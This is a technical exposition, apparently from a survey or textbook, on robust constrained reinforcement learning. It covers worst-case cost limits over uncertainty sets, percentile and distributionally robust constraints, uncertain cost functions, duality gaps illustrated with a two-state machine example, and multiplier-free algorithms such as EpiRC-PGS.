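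For the machine with a fast and a safe setting, suppose the designer allows for any fault rate from 0 to 0.10 on the fast setting and no faults on the safe one. The best feasible policy then runs fast a quarter of the time and earns a reward of 2.5. Halving the training budget by hand gave the same policy, but here the margin follows from the assumed range of fault rates. In larger problems the margin also differs between policies, because some visit state-action pairs with uncertain transition probabilities more often than others.

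### Different worst models for reward and cost

The minimum in the objective and the maximum in the constraint are taken separately, so different models can attain them. Suppose a job reaches a machine at each step with probability $p$, which is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each job the machine accepts earns a reward of 1 and causes wear that costs 0.1. If the policy accepts jobs with probability $x$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the expected discounted reward is $10px$ and the expected discounted cost is $px$. With a budget of 0.3, the best choice is $x=0.5$. Its worst-case reward is 2, at $p=0.4$, and its worst-case cost is 0.3, at $p=0.6$. The cost at $p=0.4$ is 0.2 and the reward at $p=0.6$ is 3, so no model in the set gives both worst-case values.

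Taking the worst case separately for the reward and each cost does not make the cost limits stricter than necessary. A policy passes only if it keeps every cost within its budget in every model in $U$, so a policy that fails breaks a limit in at least one of those models. However, the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for a cost. This matters when a method combines the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost, weighted by a multiplier, into one number, as the methods in the next section do. That number can be lower than the value in any single model.

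Russel and colleagues object to the separate worst cases because reward and cost are "coupled together in reality". They propose using one common model for both, chosen according to whether reward or cost matters more. In the job example, using the worst model for reward ($p=0.4$) would allow $x=0.75$, and the cost at $p=0.6$ would then be 0.45, which is 50% over budget. Using the worst model for cost keeps the cost within budget, but the predicted reward is 3 when only 2 is guaranteed. The algorithm printed in their paper samples its runs from a model chosen using only the objective and adjusts the multiplier using the constraint cost of those runs, so the cost it controls can be lower than the worst-case cost.

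### Changing the objective but not the limit

Mankowitz and colleagues define a second problem that keeps the robust constraint but measures reward only under the nominal model. They recommend it where changes in the environment are expected to affect the constraint much more than the return. They also test a version that maximizes the mean reward over the models in the set.

All three versions have the same feasible policies, because they share the same constraint. They differ only in which feasible policy they select. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, all within the cost budget in both dry and wet weather, and the nominal model is dry:

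| Route | Reward when dry | Reward when wet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |

The robot takes route A under the nominal objective, B under the worst-case objective and C under the mean. If the weather is wet, the robot on route A earns 2 instead of a possible 5 but stays within its cost budget. When exceeding the cost limit is dangerous and a low reward is only disappointing, there is a good case for making only the cost constraint robust.

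An agent that is still learning might even be optimistic about reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) describes an agent that samples several models consistent with its data and uses an upper estimate across them for both reward and cost. The high reward estimate encourages exploration, and the high cost estimate discourages risk-taking. The agent checks cost only on the sampled models, so the check is weaker than a limit over a whole uncertainty set.

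### Limits that hold with a chosen probability

A robust limit treats every model in $U$ alike, however unlikely some of them are. If the designer has a posterior, which is a probability distribution over models given the data, they can ask for less:

$$\Pr_{P\sim\text{posterior}}\big[C(\pi,P)\le b\big]\ge1-\delta.$$

This is a percentile constraint, and most work applies it to return. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's version, which looks for the policy that maximises the return reached with posterior probability $1-\delta$. They showed that the problem is NP-hard in general. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that such a problem becomes robust optimisation at a confidence level of 1.

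The confidence level strongly affects how often the machine can run fast. Suppose an engineer starts with a uniform prior over fault rates and logs 20 fast steps without a fault. The posterior then gives a 95% probability that the fault rate is at most 0.133. A 95% percentile constraint allows the machine to run fast in 18.8% of steps, for a reward of 1.88. At a confidence level of 1, the constraint has to hold for fault rates up to 1, because 20 steps without a fault can't rule out any rate below that. The machine can then run fast in only 2.5% of steps, for a reward of 0.25.

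A robust problem can stand in for a percentile constraint. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) develops this approach for return. If $U$ contains 95% of the posterior probability, every policy that is feasible for $U$ meets the 95% constraint, but a policy can meet the constraint without being feasible for $U$. Suppose the machine has two fast settings, each with 20 fault-free steps in its log, and a policy uses them equally often. With independent posteriors, there is a 95% probability that the two fault rates add up to at most 0.21. A rectangular set that contains 95% of the posterior and treats the settings alike must include rates up to 0.16 for each setting, so it allows a sum of 0.32. The robust version would therefore restrict this policy about 50% more than the percentile constraint requires.

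A percentile constraint also does not depend on how high the cost is in the excluded 5% of models. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does, because it averages the cost over the worst share of models. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, apply CVaR to the posterior at every stage of a problem with finitely many steps. They argue that the usual robust approach can be overly conservative, and their formulation accounts for the data that will arrive at later stages.

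### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

Researchers use the term "distributionally robust" for two different problems, and the cost guarantees are not the same.

A solution to the robust constrained problem keeps cost within the budget under every model in the set. The set can be a ball around the nominal transition probabilities, as in the previous section.

In the other usage, the designer has a probability distribution over whole models and isn't sure that this distribution is right. The set, which Grand-Clément calls an ambiguity set to distinguish it from an uncertainty set, contains distributions over models. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a constrained problem of this kind:

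$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[C(\pi,P)\big]\le b,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over the ambiguity set. The limit applies to the *average* cost over models under the least favourable $\beta$, so individual models can exceed it.

Their main theorem shows that a designer can get such a constraint without searching for the worst $\beta$, by starting from one distribution over models and applying a risk measure such as CVaR to it at every transition. For example, if half the machines in a fleet have a fault rate of 0.02 and half have a rate of 0.08, the worst 80% of the fleet consists of all the poor machines and three fifths of the good ones. Poor machines make up 62.5% of that group, and its average fault rate is 0.0575. Averaging over the worst 80% is therefore the same as letting an adversary raise the share of poor machines from 50% to at most 62.5%. A budget of 0.25 then allows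 each machine to run fast in 43% of steps, for a reward of 4.3. The expected cost on a poor machine is 0.35, which is over the budget.

The size of the worst share determines how close this comes to a robust limit. With a share of 100%, it is plain averaging, as in domain randomisation. With a share of 50% or less, only poor machines count, so the constraint becomes the robust one, with fast running in 31% of steps and a reward of 3.1. A controller described as "distributionally robust" may therefore keep the limit for each machine or only for the fleet on average, and a designer should check which.

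### When the cost function is wrong

So far, the models in $U$ have differed in their transitions and shared one cost function. If that function is wrong, a policy can be feasible for $U$ and still break the limit, even when the real transitions are in the set.

Optimisation favours actions whose cost a learned cost function underestimates, just as it picked whichever of the ten fast settings had the luckiest log. Suppose a cleaning robot can work in any of four zones at each step or wait at its dock. Cleaning earns a reward of 1 per step, and waiting has no reward or cost. The true cost of disturbing people is 0.10 per step in every zone. The designer estimates costs from complaints, and the estimates are 0.10 in three zones and 0.02 in the fourth, where people rarely complain. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $b=0.5$.

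With the true costs, the robot can clean in half of its steps, for a reward of 5. With the estimated costs, the best policy is to clean the fourth zone all the time. Its predicted cost is 0.2 and its reward is 10, but its real cost is 1.0, twice the budget. The estimate is 0.02 too low on average over the four zones, but 0.08 too low in the one zone that the policy visits. Widening the set of transition models would not help, because the robot always reaches the zone it chooses.

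Protecting against such errors requires a set of cost functions. Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, used one to plan for swarms of small robots. Each robot crosses a map to a target and chooses how fast to travel along each edge. Slow travel is more likely to succeed, but the expected duration must stay within a deadline. The cost is therefore travel time, and the designers know it only approximately. The real cost of each state and action is $c(s,a)+e(s,a)$, where

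$$0\le e(s,a)\le\bar e(s,a),\qquad\sum_{s,a}e(s,a)\le\Gamma.$$

The bound $\bar e(s,a)$ limits each error, and the uncertainty budget $\Gamma$ limits their total. Setting $\Gamma=0$ assumes the estimates are exact. If $\Gamma$ equals the sum of all the bounds, every estimate can be wrong by its full amount, which is equivalent to adding $\bar e$ to the costs. Values in between reflect the judgement that the errors are unlikely to all reach their bounds together.

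For the cleaning robot, let each $\bar e$ be 0.08 and let $\Gamma=0.08$, so that the cost of one zone can be off by the full 0.08. The adversary puts the whole error on the zone the policy visits most. If the robot works mainly in the fourth zone, each step there then counts as 0.10, and the highest reward within the cost budget is 5, the same as with the true costs.

The value of $\Gamma$ can also change which policy is best. Suppose all four estimates were 0.05. If every estimate could be wrong by 0.08 at once, each cleaning step would count as 0.13, and the reward would be 3.8. With $\Gamma=0.08$, a robot that divides its time equally between the zones spends only a quarter of it in the zone with the error. Each step then counts as 0.07 on average, and the reward is 7.1. Limiting the total error therefore favors policies that don't rely on a single estimate.

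### Why uncertain costs are easier than uncertain transitions

With a single transition model, the set of valid occupancy measures $\mu$ is fixed, and the total cost $\sum\mu(s,a)c(s,a)$ is linear in $\mu$ for each cost function $c$. The worst case over any set of cost functions is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex in $\mu$. The occupancy measures that satisfy the robust limit therefore form a convex set, even without rectangularity. If two policies are feasible, the policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs is feasible too. With a finite list of possible cost functions, Grand-Clément's treatment of uncertain rewards carries over directly, and the problem is a linear programme with one constraint per cost function.

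Listing all the extreme cases would be impractical for the set in Chow and colleagues. With 100 state-action pairs, equal bounds, and $\Gamma$ large enough for 50 full errors, the set has more than $10^{29}$ corners. They use linear programming duality to replace the list with a few constraints. Introduce a number $z\ge0$ and a number $y(s,a)\ge0$ for each pair, with $y(s,a)+z\ge\mu(s,a)$. For any allowed error $e$,

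$$\sum\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)\;\le\;\sum y(s,a)\,e(s,a)+z\sum e(s,a)\;\le\;\sum\bar e(s,a)\,y(s,a)+\Gamma z.$$

Duality says that the best choice of $y$ and $z$ makes the right-hand side equal to the worst error. The robust limit is therefore equivalent to

$$\sum\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)+\sum\bar e(s,a)\,y(s,a)+\Gamma z\le b,$$

which is linear in $\mu$, $y$ and $z$. The programme has two variables per state-action pair and one more, whatever the value of $\Gamma$.

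This argument fails when transitions are uncertain, because the flow equation that defines a valid occupancy measure contains $P$, so a policy has a different occupancy measure under each model. If we average the occupancy measures of two policies under $P_1$, the resulting policy doesn't generally have the average of their occupancy measures under $P_2$. Its cost under $P_2$ can be higher than that of either original policy. Kitamura and colleagues show that the link between uncertain costs and convexity holds in both directions when transitions are fixed, because minimising any convex function of the occupancy measure is equivalent to minimising the worst case over some set of cost functions. Uncertain transitions generally destroy this structure, even when the uncertainty is rectangular.

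When costs are uncertain, it also matters whether the agent can see the costs it incurs. Suppose one of two actions costs 1 per step and the other is free, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The usual definition of a policy lets it depend on past states and actions but not on past costs. The best such policy flips a coin at every step, for an expected total cost of 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that sees its first cost can choose the free action from then on, which lowers the expected total to 0.5. With a budget of 1, the problem is feasible only for the agent that sees its costs. This example is adapted from one with rewards by Grand-Clément, who shows that the advantage disappears if the uncertainty set is convex. The adversary can then make both actions cost 0.5, so the agent learns nothing from seeing its costs.

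When transitions and costs are both uncertain, their errors multiply. With a fault rate of up to 0.10 and a cost per fault of up to 1.5, the worst expected cost of a fast step is 0.15. The recursive equation from the previous section still applies if the adversary can choose transitions and costs separately for every state and action.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee does not cover models outside $U$, and when the limit binds, the best policy has no margin at the edge of $U$. For example, the machine that runs fast a quarter of the time has a cost of 0.25 at a fault rate of 0.10 and 0.30 at 0.12.

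A designer with data can choose $U$ so that it probably contains the real model. Russel and colleagues do this with a ball around each estimated row, where the sum of absolute differences from the estimate can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ samples of that row. With $\delta=0.05$, the ball construction fails in at most 5% of datasets, and the cost guarantee inherits that probability. For 10 states, 2 actions and 100 samples per row, the formula gives 0.51, a total variation radius of about 0.25. Such a ball allows a quarter of the probability in every row to move, which makes many budgets impossible to meet.

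The limit applies only to the average cost over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. If a run has a 0.1 chance of ending after each step, the machine that meets its budget at a fault rate of 0.10 has at least one fault in 20% of runs and at least two in 3.7%. Another system with no cost in 399 runs out of 400 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one would meet the same budget of 0.25.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies a limit on the probability that a single run's total cost exceeds a budget. This probability is over runs in one environment, while the one in a percentile constraint is over possible environments. If the fault rate is 0.10 and the designer allows faults in at most 5% of runs, a policy without memory can run the machine fast in only 5.2% of steps, and the reward falls from 2.5 to 0.52.

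Under a limit on the probability of a bad run, a run already counts as a violation after its first fault, so a policy that remembers that fault can allow more faults in the same run without raising the probability. An average cost limit still counts every later fault.

**Harms the cost leaves out.** A robust limit controls only the quantity the designer specified. In the swarm problem, a robot that fails stops accumulating travel time, so failures shorten the average duration. If 90% of robots succeed, a policy can meet the deadline on average while the successful robots take up to 11% longer than the deadline. Chow and colleagues consider the discrepancy small at that success rate, but it grows as failures become more common, and enlarging $U$ would not correct it.

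**Problems with no feasible policy.** Enlarging the uncertainty set never makes more policies feasible, and it may leave none, as the total variation ball around the machine's safe setting did. If none remain, the designer has to find evidence for a smaller set, raise the budget or change the system.

With a single cost limit and an (s,a)- or s-rectangular set, the designer can detect this situation in advance by solving an unconstrained robust MDP for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. That cost is the smallest limit any policy could meet, so the problem is infeasible if it is above $b$. With several cost limits, deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, as a later section explains.

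## Why Lagrange multipliers lose their guarantee

With a single model, the multiplier method works because strong duality holds and the priced objective is the return of one MDP. The first algorithms for the robust problem kept the method and replaced reward and cost by their worst cases:

$$L_U(\pi,\lambda)=\min_{P\in U}R(\pi,P)-\lambda\Big(\max_{P\in U}C(\pi,P)-b\Big).$$

The minimum and the maximum can occur at different models, as in the job example, so $L_U$ is generally not the return of any MDP, and its best value can differ from the constrained optimum.

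### A system with two states

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Restated for costs, a machine earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 in every step it runs (state $s_0$). When paused (state $s_1$), it earns no reward and incurs no cost, and it starts running again after one step. While the machine runs, the agent can let it continue (action $a_0$) or request a pause (action $a_1$), which succeeds with a probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5 and the budget is 1.9.

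Suppose the agent asks with probability $x$ in every running step. Such a policy, which treats every visit to a state alike, is called stationary. The expected discounted running time $V$ satisfies $V=1+\tfrac12(1-xq)V+\tfrac14xqV$, so $V=4/(2+xq)$. This is both the reward and the cost. The worst model for reward grants the most pauses ($q=0.75$) and the worst model for cost grants the fewest ($q=0.25$):

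$$R_U=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad C_U=\frac{16}{8+x}.$$

An agent that never asks has a cost of 2.0, which is over budget. Meeting the budget requires $x\ge8/19$, about 0.42. Asking more often lowers the reward, so the best stationary policy has $x=8/19$ and a worst-case reward of $19/11$, about 1.727.

### Two algorithms for the priced objective

Russel and colleagues alternate between the policy and the multiplier. Each round has four steps:

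1. Compute the worst-case reward and cost still to come from each state under the current policy, using the robust Bellman equation.
2. Generate runs from a model chosen by the adversary.
3. Update the policy with the ordinary policy gradient formula, but with the worst-case values in place of the ordinary ones. Actions with a higher priced value than others in the same state become more likely.
4. Raise the multiplier if the cost in the runs is over budget, and lower it otherwise.

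Wang and colleagues object that the third step does not follow the gradient of the worst-case value, because the worst model depends on the policy. The update may therefore fail to improve the policy. They make the same objection to the method of Mankowitz and colleagues, which also combines a robust evaluation with a non-robust update.

The objection is right about the update, but the reason needs some care. When a policy changes slightly, the worst model may change too, but if that model is unique, its change has no first-order effect on the worst-case value. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, use this fact, the envelope theorem, to compute gradients with the worst model held fixed. The error comes from the runs. For a fixed model $P$, the slope of the cost with respect to an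 action probability is

$$\frac{\partial C(\pi,P)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}=d_P(s)\,Q_P(s,a),$$

where $d_P(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ and $Q_P(s,a)$ is the cost still to come after taking action $a$ there. The reward term needs the visits under the worst model for reward, and the cost term needs those under the worst model for cost. Runs from a single model provide only one set of visits.

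In the two-state system, this can reverse the direction of the update. Let $x=0.8$ and $\lambda=2.3$. Compared with continuing, asking for a pause lowers future reward by 0.288 and future cost, weighted by $\lambda$, by 0.261. The machine visits the running state 1.54 times under the worst model for reward and 1.82 times under the worst model for cost. The true slope is $1.82\times0.261-1.54\times0.288\approx0.03$, so asking more often improves the Lagrangian. An update that takes all its runs from the worst model for reward uses 1.54 for both terms, gets a slope of $-0.04$, and makes the agent ask less often.

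Wang and colleagues follow the true gradient instead. With policy parameters $\theta$, step sizes $1/\beta$ and $1/\alpha$, and a small number $\kappa$ that decreases over time, each round of their algorithm computes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\Big[\lambda+\tfrac1\beta\big(C_U(\pi_\theta)-b\big)-\tfrac{\kappa}{\beta}\lambda\Big]_0^{\Lambda},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\tfrac1\alpha\nabla_\theta L_U(\pi_\theta,\lambda).$$

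The brackets keep the multiplier between 0 and a cap $\Lambda$, and a projection keeps $\theta$ within its allowed range. The $\kappa$ term pulls the multiplier slightly towards 0, and the authors call it critical for convergence.

The analysis makes three assumptions. Action probabilities must change smoothly with $\theta$. Some policy must keep its worst-case cost at least $\zeta$ below the budget, which allows the multiplier to be capped at $\Lambda=2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. The gradients of $L_U$ must also change smoothly, and this fails for contamination sets because their worst case contains the maximum of $V$ over all states. For those sets, the algorithm replaces the maximum with $\frac1\sigma\log\sum_{s}e^{\sigma V(s)}$, which is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most $\log S/\sigma$ for $S$ states. The approximation therefore slightly overstates the worst-case cost, so a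 policy that stays within the budget under the approximation also does so under the true worst case.

The algorithm provably reaches a near-stationary point, where another round would barely change the policy or the multiplier, in a number of rounds that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ in the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the multiplier there is strictly below its cap, the policy's worst-case cost is at most $2\varepsilon$ over budget. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy is near-optimal. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* describes the method as assuming strong duality, but Wang and colleagues say that strong duality may fail, and they claim only to solve the Lagrangian problem.

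They also tested the algorithm on a randomly generated MDP, a frozen-lake grid and a taxi grid, with contamination levels of 0.2 and 0.3. A non-robust multiplier method broke the worst-case limit. Their algorithm and a version of the older update both met it, though the older update earned less reward. So the wrong gradient did not keep the older update from meeting the limit on these small problems.

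### Why the single-model proof breaks

In a CMDP, reward and cost share one occupancy measure, so the priced objective is a single weighted sum. In the robust problem, let $P_r$ be the worst model for a policy's reward and $P_c$ the worst for its cost. Then

$$L_U(\pi,\lambda)=\sum\mu_{P_r}(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\lambda\sum\mu_{P_c}(s,a)\,c(s,a)+\lambda b.$$

The two sums use different occupancy measures, so we can't merge them into one return.

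Solving a robust MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$ can give a result that is too optimistic, because its adversary has to pick one model for both reward and cost. In the two-state system with $\lambda=1$, reward and cost cancel at every step, so this robust MDP has value 0 for every policy. For an agent that always asks, however, the separate worst cases are a reward of 1.45 and a cost of 1.78, a difference of $-0.32$.

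Dynamic programming fails because it has to choose the best action in each state without accounting for how often the policy visits that state. With one model, the visit count $d_P(s)$ multiplies both the reward term and the cost term, so it doesn't affect which action is best. With two models, a policy might visit a state often under $P_r$ and rarely under $P_c$. The reward term then gets more weight in that state, and how much more depends on the actions the policy takes elsewhere.

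*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. It concerns update rules that score each action using only the current value estimates, and for which choosing the best-scoring action in each state is optimal. No such rule can both shrink errors by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep and converge to the Lagrangian objective of every policy for every multiplier. A rule that tracks this objective stores one number per state, the difference between the reward value and the weighted cost value, but the next update needs the two values separately because each has its own worst-case transition probabilities.

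*Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* also identifies a special case in which dynamic programming does work. In this case, the uncertainty set is a contamination set, and the system has a fail state that it can never leave, with no reward and the worst possible outcome for every constraint. The adversary then sends the system to that state whether it is attacking the reward or a constraint, so $P_r=P_c$. The Lagrangian problem becomes an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the contamination level.

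In a simulated car-racing task, Zhang and colleagues treated going too far off the track as the fail state and reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90. The constraints limited slow driving and driving near the edge. Policies trained with smaller discount factors met the constraints under larger changes to the car's power, inertia, brakes and steering. The results are averages over three random seeds. They depend on the fail state being equally bad for everything the designer measures.

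The linear programme and the proof of strong duality by Paternain and colleagues both require the valid occupancy measures to form a convex set. Wang and colleagues construct a robust MDP whose worst-case occupancy measures form a non-convex set. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to robust MDPs, but showing that strong duality fails there would take an example with a duality gap.

### The duality gap

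The two-state system provides one. Eliminating $x$ from the formulas for reward and cost gives the best worst-case reward of a stationary policy as a function of the budget:

$$\frac{b}{3-b}\qquad\text{for }\tfrac{16}{9}\le b\le2.$$

In a CMDP this function is concave. Here it is convex, so each extra unit of budget is worth more than the one before.

On a graph of reward against cost, a multiplier is the slope of a straight line. The dual value is the height, at the budget, of the lowest straight line that nowhere falls below the curve. The curve sags between its ends, so that line joins the policy that always asks (cost 16/9, reward 16/11) to the policy that never asks (cost 2, reward 2). Its slope is the optimal multiplier, $27/11$. At a budget of 1.9, its height is

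$$2-0.1\times\frac{27}{11}=\frac{193}{110}\approx1.755.$$

The best stationary policy earns $190/110$, so the duality gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027.

At this multiplier, only two policies maximise the Lagrangian. One never asks and has a cost of 2.0, which is over budget. The other always asks and stays within budget, but earns only 1.45, about 16% less than the best feasible policy. Its Lagrangian value reaches 1.755 only because 0.30 is added for the 0.12 of the budget it leaves unused. The best feasible policy has a Lagrangian value of 1.727, within 0.0001 of the lowest value of any policy. In the single-model example with the fast and safe settings, the correct multiplier also failed to single out the best policy, but that policy was at least tied for the maximum.

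If the designer knew $q$, the gap would disappear. Reward and cost would be equal for every policy, so with a multiplier of 1 every policy would have a Lagrangian value of 1.9, the best reward within the budget.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* gives an incorrect gap of $21/22$ for this system. The paper sets a lower limit on discounted pause time instead of an upper limit on running time, and it computes the gap for a limit of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than $2/9$. In cost terms, the budget is 1 and the lowest worst-case cost is 1.78. With a limit of 1, the formulas require the agent to ask for a pause with probability 8 and give a "best" reward above the dual value, both of which are impossible. The formulas are correct for limits that a policy can meet. A limit of 0.1, equivalent to a budget of 1.9, gives a gap of $3/110$, so the theorem that a gap can exist still holds.

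The gap in this system is at most 0.028 over all feasible budgets, or about 1.6% of the best reward. A longer horizon and a wider range of models can make it larger. With $\gamma=0.99$, $q$ between 0.01 and 0.99 and a budget of 99.5, the best stationary policy earns 66.8 and the dual value is 74.8, a gap of 12%.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* notes that a gap doesn't rule out convergence of a multiplier method to the best policy, and this can happen in the two-state system. In the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, the multiplier rises from 0, where the agent stops asking and goes over budget, and falls from its cap of about 33, where the agent always asks and stays under budget. Apart from the small effect of the $\kappa$ term, the only stationary point is $x=8/19$ and $\lambda=300/121\approx2.48$, which gives the best stationary policy.

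That policy again minimizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda=2.48$, so gradient ascent on the policy alone would move away from it. Without the $\kappa$ term, small gradient steps on both the policy and $\lambda$ spiral outwards. An algorithm that fully maximizes the Lagrangian for each multiplier never finds this policy and instead switches between never asking and always asking.

### Drawing one policy per run

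Zhang and colleagues recover strong duality by allowing mixed policies. A mixed policy is a list of deterministic policies with a probability for each. The agent draws one at the start of a run and follows it until the run ends. The worst-case reward and cost of the mix are the weighted averages of those of its members, so both are linear in the probabilities. Mixing two policies therefore reaches every point on the straight line between them on the graph of reward against cost. This makes the best reward concave in the budget again, and the duality gap is zero if some policy keeps its costs strictly below the limits.

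Their algorithm is a repeated game between the policy and the multiplier. Each round has these steps:

1. Find the deterministic policy with the highest priced objective at the current multiplier.
2. Add it to the mix, giving all rounds so far equal weight, and average the multipliers in the same way.
3. Compute the highest priced value that any policy can reach against the average multiplier, and the lowest value to which any multiplier can push the mix. Stop if these two numbers are close.
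4. Otherwise, update the multiplier with an online learning method whose average regret goes to zero.

In the two-state system, the mix settles at 55% never asking and 45% always asking. Its average cost is $0.55\times2+0.45\times16/9=1.9$, exactly the budget, and its average reward is $193/110$, which equals the dual value.

The budget holds only on average over the draws, and 55% of runs follow a policy that exceeds it. If an engineer installs one drawn policy permanently on each machine, the same share of machines stays over budget. The overrun is only 0.1 here because no policy can cost more than 2.0, but the method does not limit it in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single policy from the mix may break the constraints. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* treats the mix as a redefinition of the problem, since the usual definition asks for one policy that meets the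 limit.

Blending the mix into one stationary policy doesn't solve this. Averaging the action probabilities gives an agent that asks with probability 0.45 at every step. Its cost is 1.893 and its reward is 1.711, so it happens to meet the budget but earns less than both the mix and the best stationary policy. In other problems, the blended policy could exceed the budget. Kitamura and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues and two earlier papers for equating the value of the blended policy with the average of the members' values. The two differ in general because return is neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities. This objection doesn't affect an agent that draws one policy from the mix for each run.

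Mixing also does not solve the algorithm's first step, which is to maximise the Lagrangian for a given multiplier. Zhang and colleagues can do this efficiently only for contamination sets with a fail state.

### Where gradient methods get stuck

Without dynamic programming, the main remaining option is to improve the policy by gradient steps. In a CMDP, these steps provably reach the maximum of the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers if the starting distribution covers every state. But the robust Lagrangian can have local optima that are worse than the best policy.

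Even in the two-state system, both never asking and always asking are local optima for any multiplier between about 2.01 and 3. At a multiplier of 2.6, always asking is better, with a priced value of 1.77 against 1.74. But an agent that starts with $x$ below 0.31 moves towards never asking, because at low $x$ the first extra request loses more reward than it saves in priced cost.

Kitamura and colleagues show how bad this can get. For every discount factor, they construct a problem with only two models in which the priced objective has a strict local optimum that is worse than the best value by at least

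$$\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)}.$$

For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, this is 1.7 at $\gamma=0.9$, where either signal can total at most 10, and 18.6 at $\gamma=0.99$, where either can total at most 100. The local optimum exists for every budget. For some budgets, the multiplier in the construction is also the optimal one, so tuning the multiplier perfectly would not remove the local optimum.

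In the paper's construction, one model is the worst for reward and the other is the worst for cost. The policy that gets stuck always takes the same action. Switching to the other action raises the reward in the first model but also raises the cost in the second, and at that policy the two effects cancel in every state. The gradient then has the same entry for every action in a state, and since the action probabilities must add up to 1, it gives no direction in which to move. Switching actions in every state at once would be a clear improvement, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. Changing the problem to make the stuck policy's action slightly better locally turns this flat point into a strict local optimum.

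Kitamura and colleagues call this gradient conflict. It is separate from the duality gap, because a gradient method may end at a poor policy even when there is no gap and the designer knows the right multiplier.

They also tested a multiplier method on small random problems with five cost limits each, and they set the budgets so that a feasible policy always existed. One problem type had five possible models, and another had a KL ball around each row. Over 10 random seeds, the plain multiplier method failed to find a feasible policy with the KL balls, and a version that averaged the action probabilities of successive policies failed with the five models. With a single model, averaging the occupancy measures worked, as the theory predicts, but that average has no meaning when there are several models. These problems had at most seven states, and the paper was promoting a competitor, the epigraph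 method, so the tests show only that such failures happen outside specially constructed examples. (Its authors withdrew the epigraph method's optimality guarantee in a 2026 erratum, which does not concern the result on local optima.)

Part of the difficulty is that the Lagrangian gives a bonus for unused budget, which made always asking look attractive in the two-state system. Kitamura and colleagues describe a variant by Arnob Ghosh that penalises cost above the budget and gives no bonus for cost below it. In the two-state system, any penalty weight above 3 then makes $x=8/19$ the only local optimum, and the gap disappears. In larger problems, the penalty still adds the gradient of a cost in one model to the gradient of a reward in another whenever the policy is over budget. Ghosh assumes a routine that can maximise the resulting objective but does not supply one. The epigraph method and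 RRPO, the algorithm in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*, avoid the sum by following one gradient at a time.

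## Algorithms that work without multipliers

The simplest way to stop the reward and cost gradients from cancelling is to follow only one of them at each step. If a policy's worst-case cost is over budget, the algorithm takes a step that lowers it. Otherwise, it takes a step that raises the worst-case reward. Xu, Liang and Lan introduced this rule in 2021 for constrained MDPs with a single model, as an algorithm called CRPO. It doesn't use a multiplier to weigh cost against reward, so it does not depend on strong duality.

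Under this rule, the policy keeps crossing the cost limit in both directions, so the last policy may exceed it. CRPO therefore picks its output at random from the policies it has passed through. To choose well, an algorithm needs a reference value for the reward. EpiRC-PGS uses a reward target that it finds by bisection, RRPO uses the reward of the policy it last accepted, and RNPG uses the distance from the highest reward that any policy could conceivably receive.

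### EpiRC-PGS: searching for the highest attainable reward

Kitamura and colleagues turn the objective into one more constraint. Fix a reward target $y$ and look at how far a policy falls short of it and how far it goes over budget. The larger of the two is

$$\Delta_y(\pi)=\max\big\{\,y-R_U(\pi),\;\;C_U(\pi)-b\,\big\},$$

where $R_U$ and $C_U$ are the worst-case reward and cost. With several cost limits, the maximum includes the overrun on each of them. Some policy reaches the target within the budget exactly when the smallest value of $\Delta_y$ is at most 0. A higher target can only make this value larger, so the best worst-case reward is the highest target that passes the test. Optimisation textbooks call this the epigraph form of the problem. It has no duality gap, because it only restates the original problem.

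The algorithm takes a routine that computes worst-case rewards and costs, another that computes their gradients, a step size, and the numbers of outer and inner rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the target must lie between 0 and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$.

1. Set $y$ to the midpoint of the interval of possible targets.
2. Start from any policy and repeat an inner step: compute the shortfall and the overrun, pick the larger, and move the policy along the gradient that reduces it. Then project the result back onto valid action probabilities.
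3. Keep the inner policy with the smallest $\Delta_y$. If this value is at most 0, the target is attainable, and the search continues in the upper half of the interval. If not, it continues in the lower half.
4. After the last outer round, run the inner loop once more at the highest target that passed, and return the resulting policy.

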